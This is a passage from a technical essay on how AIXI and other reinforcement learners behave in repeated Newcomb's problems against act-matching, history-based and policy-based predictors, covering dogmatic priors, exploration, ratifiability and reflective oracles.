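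Another proposal is to accept only machines that can simulate, and be simulated by, a standard reference machine using short programs. This moves the arbitrary choice to the reference machine, and it may not exclude dogmatic priors. Leike and Hutter show that a dogmatic machine needs at most −log₂ ε bits, rounded up, to simulate the ordinary one. That is 11 bits if ε = 0.0005 is small enough to lock the agent into two-boxing. The length of the program the ordinary machine needs to simulate the dogmatic one depends partly on how complicated π is, and "always two-box" is about as simple as a policy can be.

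The appeal to naturalness gives some reason to dismiss a prior that somebody rigged on purpose, but it doesn't address the table above, where an unremarkable gap of 20 bits and a discount factor of 0.999 were enough to stop the agent from trying one-boxing. Nobody has calculated the corresponding odds for the full mixture on any particular machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on learning among several agents, suggests instead remedying bad priors by adding good exploration components such as Thompson sampling.

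### Adding exploration

The simplest addition is a rule that sometimes overrides the value calculation. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose its action in one round out of ten, it will one-box about once every 20 rounds, whatever its prior. With an act-matching predictor of 99% accuracy, the agent will almost certainly receive the million the first time this happens, which refutes both the "always empty" and punishment hypotheses. If the box happens to be empty, the punishment hypothesis is still refuted the next time the agent two-boxes and receives $1,000. The dogmatic prior stops determining AIXI's behaviour in the same way, which leaves AIXI with the ordinary mixture ξ and some evidence in favour of one-boxing.

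With a fixed rate of exploration, though, the coin still makes the agent two-box about once every 20 rounds after it has learned to one-box, at an expected cost of $979,000 each time. The agent would do better to explore less often as it learns.

A Thompson sampling agent explores by drawing one environment at random, with probabilities equal to its posterior weights, and acting as if that environment were the true one. In the version that Leike and colleagues study, the agent follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, which is long enough to contain nearly all of the discounted weight, and then draws again. They prove that the agent's expected value approaches the optimum in every environment in the class.

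In the two-hypothesis example, each draw has about a one-in-a-million chance of selecting exact matching. That chance stays the same as long as the agent two-boxes, so the agent will eventually one-box with probability 1. Leike and colleagues use an example of the same form, in which an untested hypothesis keeps a constant chance of selection until the agent takes the actions that would refute it. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 459 rounds per draw, the average wait is about 480 million rounds. A dogmatic prior with ε = 0.0005 would make it about 2,000 times longer. Random trials are far quicker here because they don't depend on the prior.

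Exploring can also be a mistake by the agent's own standards. Leike and colleagues describe a bandit with one safe arm that pays almost the maximum and n other arms, of which one pays the maximum and the rest pay nothing. A sufficiently impatient Bayes-optimal agent stays with the safe arm and gives up a tiny amount per round. Thompson sampling tries n/2 of the other arms on average before it finds the best one. And if the punishment hypothesis were true, the agent would lose every later reward by trying one-boxing, the same trial that frees it from two-boxing in the ordinary game.

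### Does the predictor foresee the trial?

Leike and colleagues assume that the random draw in Thompson sampling is independent of everything else. But an act-matching predictor has in effect foreseen the draw, since the contents of the box match the action that results from it. In the simulations by Meyer and colleagues, too, the predictions were as good for the learners' random trials as for their considered choices.

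An agent that has two-boxed for a long time may take one box for the first time because its value calculation favours a trial, or because of a random draw that makes it one-box in 1% of rounds. Some predictors may treat these two cases differently.

| Predictor | Box when the agent's calculation calls for the trial | Box when a 1% random draw produces the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Act-matching, 99% accurate | Full with probability 0.99 | Full with probability 0.99 |
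| Policy-based, filling the box with the probability that the agent one-boxes (Hoang's rule) | Full | Full with probability 0.01 |
| Nozick's being, who leaves the box empty for players who randomise | Almost certainly full | Almost certainly empty |
| History-based, forecasting a repeat of the last choice | Empty | Empty |

The second row shows how exploration can strengthen the case for two-boxing. Under Hoang's rule, an agent that one-boxes at random in 1% of rounds finds the box full 1% of the time, whichever action it takes. One-boxing then averages $10,000 and two-boxing $11,000. If the agent compares the matching hypothesis with one in which the box is nearly always empty, each empty box after one-boxing cuts the odds of matching by a factor of about 99. The agent's payout estimates are accurate for a player who usually two-boxes and deviates in a single round, but the trials provide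 no data on what the predictor would do if the agent usually one-boxed.

If the agent tries one-boxing because its own calculation favors it, the trial is part of its policy, so a predictor that knows the policy can foresee the trial and fill the box. With the same predictor and prior odds of 2⁻²⁰, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9999 would find the million in its first round and keep one-boxing. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% rate of random trials would mostly find empty boxes and become more confident in taking both.

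## What if the predictor goes by the agent's past choices?

If the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice, one-boxing costs the agent $1,000 now but puts the million in the next round's box. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long the agent has to wait for the next round and how heavily it discounts the delay.

### An ordinary environment

A short program can reproduce this predictor exactly. It stores the agent's last action, puts the million in the box if that action was one-boxing, and calculates the payout after the agent acts. AIXI's class contains such a program for every computable rule based on the agent's past choices. Each program fixes the box's contents before it reads the current action, so two-boxers can't object that it gets the order of events wrong, as they do with the matching model.

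Making the box transparent hardly changes anything, because an agent that knows the predictor's rule and remembers its own choices can already tell what an opaque box contains. Seeing the million is one more percept, and its probability depends only on the agent's earlier actions.

Causal and evidential decision theory agree here. Once the agent knows the rule and its own history, P(s | a) and P(s) are equal, because the current action carries no further information about the current box. Both theories also count the action's effect on later boxes, which is ordinary causal influence. But a player who had forgotten his earlier choices might treat his present urge to two-box as a sign of what he did last time, and the two theories would disagree again. AIXI doesn't have this problem because it uses its complete history.

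An agent that always makes the same choice can't distinguish a last-choice predictor from an act-matching one, since both are nearly always right about it. When the agent switches, the last-choice predictor is always wrong, while an act-matching predictor with 99% accuracy is wrong only 1% of the time. Each wrong forecast at a switch multiplies the odds of a last-choice predictor over an act-matching one by 100. If the predictor instead knows the agent's policy, AIXI could mistake the predictor's response to that policy for an effect of its own past acts.

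### How patient the agent has to be

Suppose the box is full exactly when the agent's last choice was one box. Two-boxing gains $1,000 now and loses $1,000,000 in the next round, whether or not the current box is full. One-boxing is best when

$$\gamma\cdot 1{,}000{,}000>1{,}000,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \gamma>0.001$$

An agent that valued a dollar in the next round at half a cent would still one-box. With a transparent box, its behaviour might look strange to someone watching a single round. It would take the million it could already see and leave the extra $1,000 behind. If it had lapsed and taken both boxes the round before, it would see that the box was empty, still take only that box, and get nothing.

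A predictor with a longer memory demands more patience. Suppose the box is full only if the last k choices were all one box. An agent with an empty record has to give up $1,000 in each of k rounds before it finds a full box. If it then keeps one-boxing, it receives a million in every later round. Compared with two-boxing forever, this pays when

$$\gamma^k\cdot\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1-\gamma}>\frac{1{,}000}{1-\gamma},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \gamma^k>0.001$$

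| Choices the predictor checks (k) | Total given up while building the record | Discount factor above which building it pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | 0.001 |
| 2 | $2,000 | 0.032 |
| 3 | $3,000 | 0.1 |
| 10 | $10,000 | 0.501 |
| 100 | $100,000 | 0.933 |
| 1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.993 |

Even for k = 1,000, slightly more than one full box covers all the money the agent gives up. The threshold is high because of the delay.

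An agent needs to value the future much less to keep a complete record than to build one. Two-boxing always gains it $1,000 but loses it the million in the next round, so the discount factor threshold for keeping the record is 0.001 for every k. Between the two thresholds, the agent's behaviour depends on its past. With k = 100 and a discount factor of 0.9, an agent with a complete record one-boxes forever, while an agent with an empty record two-boxes forever. An agent with a partial record completes it if it needs at most 65 more rounds. A single random act of two-boxing would break a complete record, and the agent would then two-box forever.

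Random exploration can therefore do harm here, although it helps against an act-matching predictor. If the agent tosses a fair coin to decide in one round out of ten and one-boxes in all the others, its chance of one-boxing ten times in a row is about 60%, but its chance of doing so 1,000 times in a row is about 5 × 10⁻²³.

These thresholds assume that the agent knows the rule. If it gave the rule a probability of only 1% and otherwise expected the box to stay empty, γᵏ would need to exceed about 0.091 in the transparent version. There, the agent can look in the box after k rounds without losing any reward. For k = 1,000, the discount factor would have to be above 0.9976.

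### A known last round

Hutter's original agent has a fixed lifetime, so it knows which round is its last. One-boxing gains nothing in that round, so the agent takes both boxes. Under the last-choice rule, one-boxing is still better in every earlier round. In the second-to-last round, for example, it costs $1,000 but puts a million in the final box. Over 100 rounds that begin with a full box, the best plan is to one-box 99 times and then two-box, for a total of $100,001,000. Two-boxing throughout would earn $1,100,000.

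Two rational players can fare much worse. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers 100 rounds of this game between players who know the number of rounds, each other's preferences and each other's rationality, and concludes that they defect every time. The usual argument starts from the last round. Both players will defect in round 100 whatever has happened before, so cooperating in round 99 can't change what happens in round 100, and they defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

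This argument works only if the predictor anticipates the agent's choices. A history-based predictor fills the box in the final round because the agent one-boxed in round 99, even though the agent is about to take both boxes. A predictor that anticipated the final two-boxing would leave that box empty, and the agent would lose its reason to one-box in round 99.

With a longer memory, the predictor can make the investment pointless well before the end. If an agent with an empty record has n rounds left, and n is greater than k, building the record pays when

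$$1{,}000{,}000\,(n-k)+1{,}000>1{,}000\,n$$

For k = 1,000, the agent has two equally good options with 1,001 rounds left. It can take $1,000 in each round, or earn nothing for 1,000 rounds and then collect $1,001,000 in the last. With fewer rounds left, it should two-box in every round.

The analysis is simpler if the agent doesn't know when the game will end. Suppose there is always the same probability γ of another round, and the agent doesn't discount future money. The earlier thresholds for γ then apply unchanged. Against the last-choice rule, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever γ exceeds one in a thousand.

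### An experiment with responsive opponents

Nobody has run AIXI against a history-based Newcomb predictor, but Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, tested simpler learners on something close to it. They used five games in which two players each choose between two actions, including the prisoner's dilemma with these rewards for the learner:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
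|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Learner defects | 4 | 1 |

The four rewards rank in the same order as the four payouts in Newcomb's problem, where cooperating corresponds to one-boxing and the opponent's cooperation corresponds to a full box. David Lewis drew this connection in *Prisoners Dilemma* (1979), where a prisoner who cooperates gets no reward himself but causes his partner to receive a million dollars in an opaque box.

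Several of the opponents follow the rules above. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move, so it is the last-choice rule with a full box in the first round. Two-tit for tat and three-tit for tat start by defecting and cooperate only after the learner has cooperated two or three times in a row, so they are the "last k choices" rule with k = 2 and k = 3, starting from an empty record. The opponent always moves without access to the learner's current move, so the design excludes act-matching predictors.

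One learner, AIξ, is a Bayesian agent that plans like AIXI but considers far fewer hypotheses. Each of its models makes the opponent's next move depend only on what both players did in the previous round. It estimates the probabilities by Laplace's rule, so if the opponent has made a certain move in N of n similar situations, the estimate for next time is (N + 1)/(n + 2). In the main version, the agent starts by planning eight steps ahead, plans one step fewer each round until it reaches two, and then returns to eight. It doesn't know the rewards at first. Poland and Hutter had it allow for an imaginary gain far larger than any real one, which encouraged it to explore until it knew all the rewards.

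The other learner, FoE (for "Follow or Explore"), has no model of the opponent. It chooses among 16 experts, each a fixed table that gives a move for every possible outcome of the previous round. It usually follows an expert that has done well and sometimes picks one at random. The chosen expert plays for a block of rounds, and the blocks grow longer over time. Runs with FoE lasted 20,000 rounds, while runs with only the faster AIξ usually lasted 100.

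In the prisoner's dilemma, AIξ soon learned to defect against an opponent that moved at random, and to cooperate with tit for tat and two-tit for tat. It never learned to cooperate with three-tit for tat. FoE learned much more slowly but did learn to cooperate with three-tit for tat.

AIξ failed against three-tit for tat because it had to discover the rule. If it had known the rule, cooperating would have earned it more reward over as few as five rounds. Poland and Hutter explain that a plan to cooperate three times in a row starts with a low probability of success, so the agent would have to look very far beyond the third move to find enough expected reward to justify the attempt. The computation grows exponentially with that distance. Laplace's rule makes the problem worse, because each failed attempt lowers AIξ's estimate of the probability that a defecting opponent will cooperate in response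 to cooperation. The estimate starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/3 after one failed attempt and to 1/4 after two, just before the third would have succeeded.

AIξ also lacked the right models. Its models look back only one round, so none of them matches two-tit for tat or three-tit for tat exactly. The best it can do is treat the opponent's response as random, for example with a probability of 1/2 for two-tit for tat. AIXI's model class contains both rules.

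FoE succeeds because it follows one expert for a whole block, which gives an expert that always cooperates time to earn its reward. Under the simulations' schedule, blocks are about seven rounds long at the end of a 20,000-round run. They would become 1,000 rounds long only after more than 10¹⁵ rounds of play, so FoE would be of little use against a predictor that checks 1,000 past choices.

The other games show that AIξ has trouble with long streaks of any move, not just cooperation. In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation pays 4 and mutual defection pays 2. AIξ failed against two-tit for tat there until the researchers increased its planning depth from eight to nine. In Chicken, each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates. AIξ gave in to an opponent that would cooperate only after three defections in a row, although it beat one that gave way after two. FoE beat the opponent that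 required three.

Cooperation was much harder to reach when the opponent was also learning. Two copies of AIξ made identical moves in every round of the prisoner's dilemma, so neither saw what would happen if their moves differed. Giving them different planning depths broke the symmetry, but they still didn't learn to cooperate. AIξ and FoE tended to settle on mutual defection, as did two copies of FoE. In Stag Hunt, AIξ and FoE learned to cooperate in almost half of the runs.

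These results make it plausible that a Bayesian learner would quickly learn to one-box against the last-choice rule. They are weaker evidence about longer memories, because Newcomb's prizes are much more lopsided than the prisoner's dilemma rewards. With those rewards, building a record is worthwhile for a discounting agent only if γᵏ exceeds 1/3, compared with 0.001 for Newcomb's problem. A chance of winning a million might have led AIξ to keep trying for three rounds. Poland and Hutter didn't test such prizes, longer streaks, the full universal mixture or predictors that read the learner's policy.

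### Is this still Newcomb's problem?

In *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, Schmidt-Petri (2004) argues that the puzzle disappears once we specify whether the game is repeated. Building on Lewis, he treats the predictor as the other player in a prisoner's dilemma. Results from game theory then support two-boxing in a single game and one-boxing in a game that repeats indefinitely. He argues that Nozick's description leaves this open, so people disagree because they imagine different games. He also explains the predictor's success by the symmetry of the game, since two players who both want to maximise their payoffs will behave alike.

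In a similar argument that has circulated online, the predictor goes by the player's previous choice instead of predicting the current one, so it plays tit for tat. The assumption is that the player settles on one choice for good, which makes the previous choice a perfect guide to the current one. Constant one-boxing earns more than constant two-boxing, and the argument's conclusion is that a player should one-box in the original problem too.

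The conclusion doesn't follow, because the assumption rules out the option the two-boxer defends. A player who can change his mind does best to one-box until the last round and then take both boxes. Schmidt-Petri avoids this mistake by recommending two-boxing in the single game, but has to assume that the predictor has something to win or lose, which Nozick's description doesn't include. A predictor that fills boxes by a fixed rule has no preferences that could make it behave like a rational player.

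The opposing view is that repetition has no bearing on the puzzle. In repeated play, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains, a player can use its current move to reward or punish the other's earlier moves and so encourage cooperation later. This is how reputation works, and a causal decision theorist can accept it without changing the theory. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) likewise calls repeated play a very different mechanism from cooperation in a single game based on the players' similarity, though the two can lead to similar theorems. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) finds some analogy between players who predict each other and players who remember one round, but points out that memory allows a richer set of strategies, because a player can respond to the combination of both players' previous moves.

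This second view is more convincing for an agent like AIXI. Newcomb's problem requires a correlation between the act and the box's contents that remains after the player has accounted for everything he knows. With a history-based predictor, no such correlation remains for an agent that knows the rule and remembers its choices, because it already knows what the box contains. Even in the last round, where reputation no longer matters, there is no puzzle, because the agent should take the extra $1,000 under both causal and evidential decision theory.

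Schmidt-Petri may still be right about why people find one-boxing attractive, since most human dealings with good judges of character are repeated. Hurley (1991), in *Newcomb's problem, prisoners' dilemma, and collective action*, suggests a rival explanation that doesn't involve repetition, which is that people naturally, but without justification, assume that the player and the predictor can bring about an agreed outcome together. Spohn, in *Dependency Equilibria*, tries to show that cooperation can be rational even in a single prisoner's dilemma. He allows the players' actions to be correlated and has each agent include its own decisions in its causal picture. If his argument works, one-boxing can be rational even when the game is played only once.

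## What if the predictor knows the agent's policy, and does learning then settle?

A policy-based predictor, unlike a history-based one, responds to what the agent is disposed to do next. Under Hoang's rule, the probability that it fills the opaque box equals the probability that the agent will one-box. The agent does best if it is certain to one-box, but whatever its policy is, taking both boxes in a given round would earn it more than taking one.

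### The best action and the best policy

Bell and colleagues study this problem with smaller prizes. One-boxing pays 10 if the box is full and nothing if it is empty, and two-boxing pays 15 or 5. Let p be the probability that the agent's policy gives to one-boxing. The box is then full with probability p, whichever action the draw produces, so the expected payoffs are

$$\text{one-boxing: }10p\qquad\text{two-boxing: }10p+5$$

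$$\text{the whole policy: }p\cdot 10p+(1-p)(10p+5)=5+5p$$

| Probability of one-boxing (p) | One-boxing rounds average | Two-boxing rounds average | All rounds average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (if it ever happened) | 5 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 6.25 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 8.75 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 (if it ever happened) | 10 |

Two-boxing pays 5 more in every row, but the overall average doubles from the top row to the bottom. No agent can regularly collect the 15 in the bottom row, because it would have to keep two-boxing while its policy gave two-boxing zero probability. With the usual prizes, a policy that one-boxes with probability p earns $1,000 + $999,000p on average, so each extra percentage point of one-boxing adds $9,990.

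Bell and colleagues compare this with autonomous vehicles. Suppose a vehicle randomly drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, and other drivers can't tell which day is which. The careful days bring fewer accidents, which presumably outweighs the slower trips. But if every vehicle of this type always drove carefully, people would find out and cut in front of it. Trips would take much longer, and some of the safety benefit would disappear. Careful driving corresponds to two-boxing here, because it is the better choice on any given day but leads to worse results when other drivers expect it.

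They think a policy-based predictor is more realistic for AI systems than an act-matching one. A program can act pseudo-randomly, and someone who knows its source code may know the probabilities but not the outcome of each draw. They call a problem continuous if its rewards and transitions change continuously as the policy changes. Examples include Newcomb's problem with Hoang's rule and any problem in which the predictor estimates the agent's probabilities by running its program many times.

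### What a learner can settle on

The learners in this work are value-based, like SARSA, and have no model of the environment. Whether they can settle on a policy depends on whether it is ratifiable, meaning that it takes only actions that are best given that the agent is following this policy. Let $q_\pi(a)$ be the true expected reward of action a when the agent follows policy π. In a problem with a single state, π is ratifiable if

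$$\pi(a)>0\quad\text{implies}\quad q_\pi(a)=\max_b q_\pi(b)$$

In Newcomb's problem, only "always two-box" satisfies this condition. Constant one-boxing fails because two-boxing would pay 15 instead of 10, and every mixture fails because it sometimes takes the worse action.

Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner's policy converges, the limit must be ratifiable. The theorem assumes that the probability of the learner picking an action with nearly the highest estimate approaches 1, and that if its policy converges, its estimates approach the true values for the limiting policy. In continuous problems, Q-learning and SARSA meet the second condition if they keep trying every action forever and use suitable learning rates. The theorem holds because if the limiting policy took an inferior action, the learner would eventually estimate a higher value for a better one and move away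 from that policy.

A learner that stops exploring is much less constrained. Its estimates have to be accurate only for actions it takes infinitely often, so the theorem requires only that all the actions in its final policy be equally rewarding. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this weaker condition, including constant one-boxing. A learner that one-boxes early and never tries two-boxing again can therefore settle on the best policy simply because it stopped exploring.

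Bell and colleagues also use a fixed-point theorem to show that every continuous problem has at least one ratifiable policy, though it may not be a good one. In their coordination game, the agent and an opponent who uses the same policy each receive 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing otherwise. "Always a" and "always b" are both ratifiable, and so is choosing a with probability 1/3, which earns only 2/3 on average.

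### Learners that never settle

A learner may not reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. In the Death in Damascus problem, the agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to each city with the probability that the agent's policy assigns to that city. The agent gets 10 if it avoids Death and nothing otherwise. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. It is also the best policy and earns 5 on average.

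An ε-greedy learner usually takes the action with the higher estimated value, but occasionally picks at random. If it explores forever at an ever lower rate, it cannot converge here, because it never chooses between the two cities with equal probability. Its estimates keep making it switch cities, and Death always knows which one it currently prefers. With a 1% chance of choosing the other city, it earns about 0.2 on average. It may visit the cities equally often over many rounds, but that does not have the same effect as randomising evenly in each round.

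A softmax learner can do better because its probabilities vary smoothly with its estimates. A temperature controls how strongly it favours the action with the higher estimate, and normally falls over time. Bell and colleagues tested such learners on a version of the problem in which meeting Death in Aleppo still pays 5. The only ratifiable policy, also the best one, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. In 5,000-round simulations, with at least 20,000 runs for each cooling schedule, the learners reliably converged to this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

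Slow cooling doesn't always help. The Repellor Problem has three actions in a cycle, with a₁ following a₃. The expected reward of action $a_i$ is

$$\pi(a_{i+1})+C\,\pi(a_i)\prod_{j}\left(\pi(a_j)-\tfrac14\right)$$

C is a large constant, and the second term applies only while every action has a probability of at least 1/4. The even mixture is the only ratifiable policy. Near it, the second term gives the largest bonus to whichever action is slightly more probable than the others, so the learner moves further away. Farther out, the bonus disappears and the first term keeps the learner moving. When the learner mostly chooses a₂, a₁ has the highest reward. Once it favours a₁, the highest reward shifts to a₃, and then back to a₂ once it favours a₃.

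Bell and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, a learner's policy never converges in this problem if the learner explores forever, updates all its estimates at the same learning rate, and becomes ever more sensitive to small differences between them. A softmax learner becomes more sensitive in this way as its temperature falls to zero. The proof also requires random rewards that keep the estimates from ever being exactly equal.

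They suspect the same thing happens in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays each move with the same probability as the agent, where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. In five simulated runs, softmax learners did not settle. Five ε-greedy learners with 1% exploration kept switching between actions, and each phase lasted longer than the one before. Even the share of rounds in which they played rock didn't seem to approach a limit, though neither observation has been proved.

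For single-state problems, Bell and colleagues also prove a constraint on these long-run shares for learners, such as ε-greedy ones, whose exploration dies away. If the shares approach a limit, all actions that keep a positive share must give the same reward when each is the agent's settled choice. In Newcomb's problem, settled one-boxing gives a reward of 10 and settled two-boxing gives 5, so the limit must be 100% for one of the two actions.

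That action need not be two-boxing. The following illustration is not a published result. An ε-greedy learner with 1% exploration averages the rewards from each action and begins by one-boxing, which averages about 9.9. When it first two-boxes at random, the box is almost certainly full and the learner gets 15, so it now prefers two-boxing. The predictor knows this and leaves the box empty. Two payouts of 5 bring the two-boxing average down to 8.3, and the learner goes back to one-boxing. Later random acts of two-boxing also make it briefly prefer two-boxing, and in the long run each leads to about one deliberate act of two-boxing. The learner one-boxes in about 98% of rounds and earns about 9.9 per round.

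If the same learner begins by two-boxing, it almost certainly finds an empty box when it first tries one-boxing, so it stays with two-boxing, for an average payoff of about 5.05. Both histories are consistent with the theorem, because the two-boxer settles on the ratifiable policy and the one-boxer keeps relapsing and so never settles. If the one-boxer explored ever more rarely without stopping, its share of one-boxing would approach 100% by the same reasoning. The theorem therefore does not imply that simple learners always end up two-boxing against a policy-based predictor.

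An agent can avoid these problems by assigning values to whole policies, since the last column of the table above increases with p. Aryal and colleagues built such an agent, which chooses the value of p with the highest expected payoff from a list of candidates. Their predictor has accuracy α and forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The agent one-boxed whenever α exceeded the break-even accuracy of 0.55. Their framework, infra-Bayesianism, judges a policy by its worst case over a set of hypotheses, but this probably had little effect on the result. The agent had nothing to learn, so ordinary expected value would have favoured the same policies. Learning a policy's value from experience is harder. Bell and colleagues mention work on learning to predict rewards directly from the policy, but say it is not yet clear whether this is practical.

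### Why AIXI may still one-box

The ratifiability theorem relies on a learner having settled on a policy, having accurate estimates for that policy, and taking the actions with the highest estimates. AIXI also takes the action with the highest estimated value, although its estimate includes future rewards and the benefits of learning. But even with a suitable model in its class, its forecast for an action it has stopped taking may stay wrong. So at most the weaker test applies to AIXI, and constant one-boxing passes it.

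The non-convergence results depend more heavily on how the learners store experience. The learners keep one number for each action, which mixes rewards earned under different policies. AIXI remembers the whole history and considers models in which payouts change over time or depend on earlier choices, so it could notice that the reward from two-boxing falls whenever it two-boxes regularly. It is not known whether AIXI would settle in the Repellor Problem. Bell and colleagues leave the study of learners that model their environment to future work.

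AIXI also differs from these learners because it normally doesn't randomise. Its formula selects one action except in ties, so its policy one-boxes with probability 0 or 1 after every history. Under Hoang's rule, the box is then full exactly when AIXI one-boxes. The payouts match those from a perfect act-matching predictor, so if AIXI ever tries one-boxing, the evidence for the matching program grows as it did with that predictor.

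A rival program might predict that the box is now always full, whatever AIXI does. If this program gained enough weight, AIXI would take both boxes, expecting $1,001,000. The predictor would have foreseen that choice and left the box empty, so AIXI would receive only $1,000, and the program would lose almost all its weight because its prediction was false.

The matching program is nonetheless wrong about this game. It predicts an empty box whenever AIXI two-boxes, but a committed one-boxer that two-boxed because of a random fault would still find the million. AIXI never observes this because it never departs from its own policy. Its one-boxing depends on a false prediction about an action it doesn't take.

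A more accurate hypothesis would calculate AIXI's choice from the history, fill the box accordingly and only then read the actual action. AIXI's class contains no such program, because no program can compute AIXI's choices exactly. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers. In this game, lacking the accurate hypothesis may earn AIXI nearly a million dollars a round.

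### Hypotheses that contain the agent

The same gap, called the grain of truth problem, appears whenever Bayesian agents have to predict each other. Each agent's prior should give some weight to the other's true policy, but adding a policy to the class can change which policies are optimal, and the new optimal policy may lie outside the class. Leike and colleagues describe a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player considers only policies that cooperate until some fixed round or until the opponent defects, then always defect. The best response to any prior over these policies is another policy of the same kind, but this is no longer true if the class also includes tit for tat.

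Their solution uses a reflective oracle, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). A program can query the oracle about whether a given program, which may use the same oracle, outputs 1 with probability greater than some number x. The oracle answers "yes" if the probability is above x and "no" if it is below, and it may answer at random if the two are equal. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it is itself more likely to output 1 or 0, then outputs the less likely one. Any definite answer would be false, but if the oracle gives each answer with equal probability, the program outputs 1 half the time and neither answer is wrong.

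Leike and colleagues replace AIXI's programs with programs that can consult a fixed reflective oracle. They prove that this class contains the Bayesian mixture over itself, and that every environment in it, including the mixture, has an optimal policy computable with the oracle. An agent that plans with the mixture can therefore give positive weight to environments containing other agents of equal power. They also show that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), this gives the reflective version of AIXI a randomised algorithm that can be stopped at any time for a provisional answer.

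The new class can express the hypothesis that "the contents are drawn from my policy". A program expressing it queries the oracle for the probability that the agent's own program one-boxes after the current history, fills the box with that probability and then reads the action. If the agent is certain of this hypothesis and only the current round matters, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing, however likely the box is to be full. The agent therefore two-boxes, finds the box empty and receives $1,000.

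The agent knows that the predictor is copying its policy, but its value formula doesn't use this fact in the way a one-boxer would want. The formula changes the action that enters the environment and holds the environment fixed, including the copy of the agent's program inside the predictor. Fallenstein and colleagues describe agents of this kind as causal decision theorists. Their agents compare two actions by asking the oracle about a program that outputs 1 with probability

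$$\frac{u(\text{action }1)-u(\text{action }0)+1}{2}$$

Here u is expected utility on a scale from 0 to 1. If action 1 is two-boxing, the extra $1,000 makes this probability about 0.5005, which is above one half, so the oracle has to recommend two-boxing whatever the box contains. In Death in Damascus, by contrast, any definite recommendation would send Death to the same city, so the oracle must recommend each city half the time. The agent then earns 5, which an ε-greedy learner can't achieve.

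Having the right hypothesis in the class doesn't mean that the agent will come to believe it. If the agent never randomises, exact matching and the policy-copying hypothesis predict the same payouts, so its evidence never changes the ratio of their weights. If these are the only two hypotheses, one-boxing has the higher expected payout in the current round whenever exact matching has a weight above 0.001. For the agent to two-box, the policy-copying program would have to be about ten bits shorter than the matching program, which seems unlikely because the policy-copying program has to describe the agent as well as the game. But if the agent sometimes chose by a fair coin, the box would fail to match its choice in about half of those rounds. The first failure would reduce the weight of exact matching to zero, and the agent would then two-box.

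### When future choices depend on past ones

The argument for two-boxing assumed that the current action has no effect on later rounds. A policy can depend on the history, though, and so can the forecasts of a predictor that knows the policy. Consider the policy "one-box until I have ever two-boxed, and two-box after that". This example is an illustration, not a published result. As long as the record is clean, the predictor expects one-boxing and fills the box. One act of two-boxing would gain $1,000 immediately, but the policy would then call for two-boxing forever, and every later box would be empty. One-boxing is better if

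$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot 999{,}000>1{,}000$$

One-boxing can be ratifiable when the policy remembers past choices. For example, an agent can one-box as long as it has never two-boxed, and two-box forever after a lapse. Before any lapse, one-boxing is best whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.001. After a lapse, the large box is empty, so two-boxing is best. Every action the policy calls for is therefore the best one for an agent that follows it. "Always two-box" is ratifiable too. The single-state theorem covers only policies without memory, so it does not apply to the one-boxing policy. A known last round would rule out the one-boxing policy, by the same backward reasoning as in the 100-round prisoner's dilemma.

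We can't use the convergence theorem for games to choose between these policies. Leike and colleagues consider players who start without knowing the game or even that other players exist. If the game and a player's policy are computable with the oracle, and the policy is asymptotically optimal on average in every environment of the class, the probability that the policy is an ε-best response approaches 1. A policy is an ε-best response if no other policy would earn the player more than ε extra in the environment it faces, which includes the other players' policies. Thompson samplers can meet these conditions.

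When the predictor copies the player's policy, the copy is part of the player's environment and stays fixed when we compare the player's possible policies. Constant two-boxing is then a best response to a predictor that expects constant two-boxing, even though the player would earn more if it one-boxed and the predictor knew it would. The history-dependent policy is also a best response. Leike and colleagues add that the players typically don't learn what would happen after histories they never reach.

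How a Thompson sampler explores may affect which policy it reaches. Suppose a sampler has only two hypotheses, that the prediction matches its action with 99% accuracy and that the box is nearly always empty, and keeps each draw for 459 rounds. When it first draws the matching hypothesis, the predictor considers one-boxing very unlikely, so the first box is almost certainly empty. But one-boxing in that round reveals which hypothesis the sampler has drawn. A predictor that knows the algorithm then expects one-boxing for the rest of the block and fills the next 458 boxes. Each full box multiplies the odds of the matching hypothesis by 99. In the earlier example, random trials in single rounds had the opposite effect.

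Bayesian players without extra exploration can fail to reach equilibrium. Leike and colleagues describe two players in matching pennies, where one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Dogmatic priors can make the first player repeat heads, heads, tails forever while the second always shows heads. The first player then wins two thirds of the rounds, although either player could win every round by learning the other's pattern. Neither tries anything else because each expects that doing so would bring zero reward forever.

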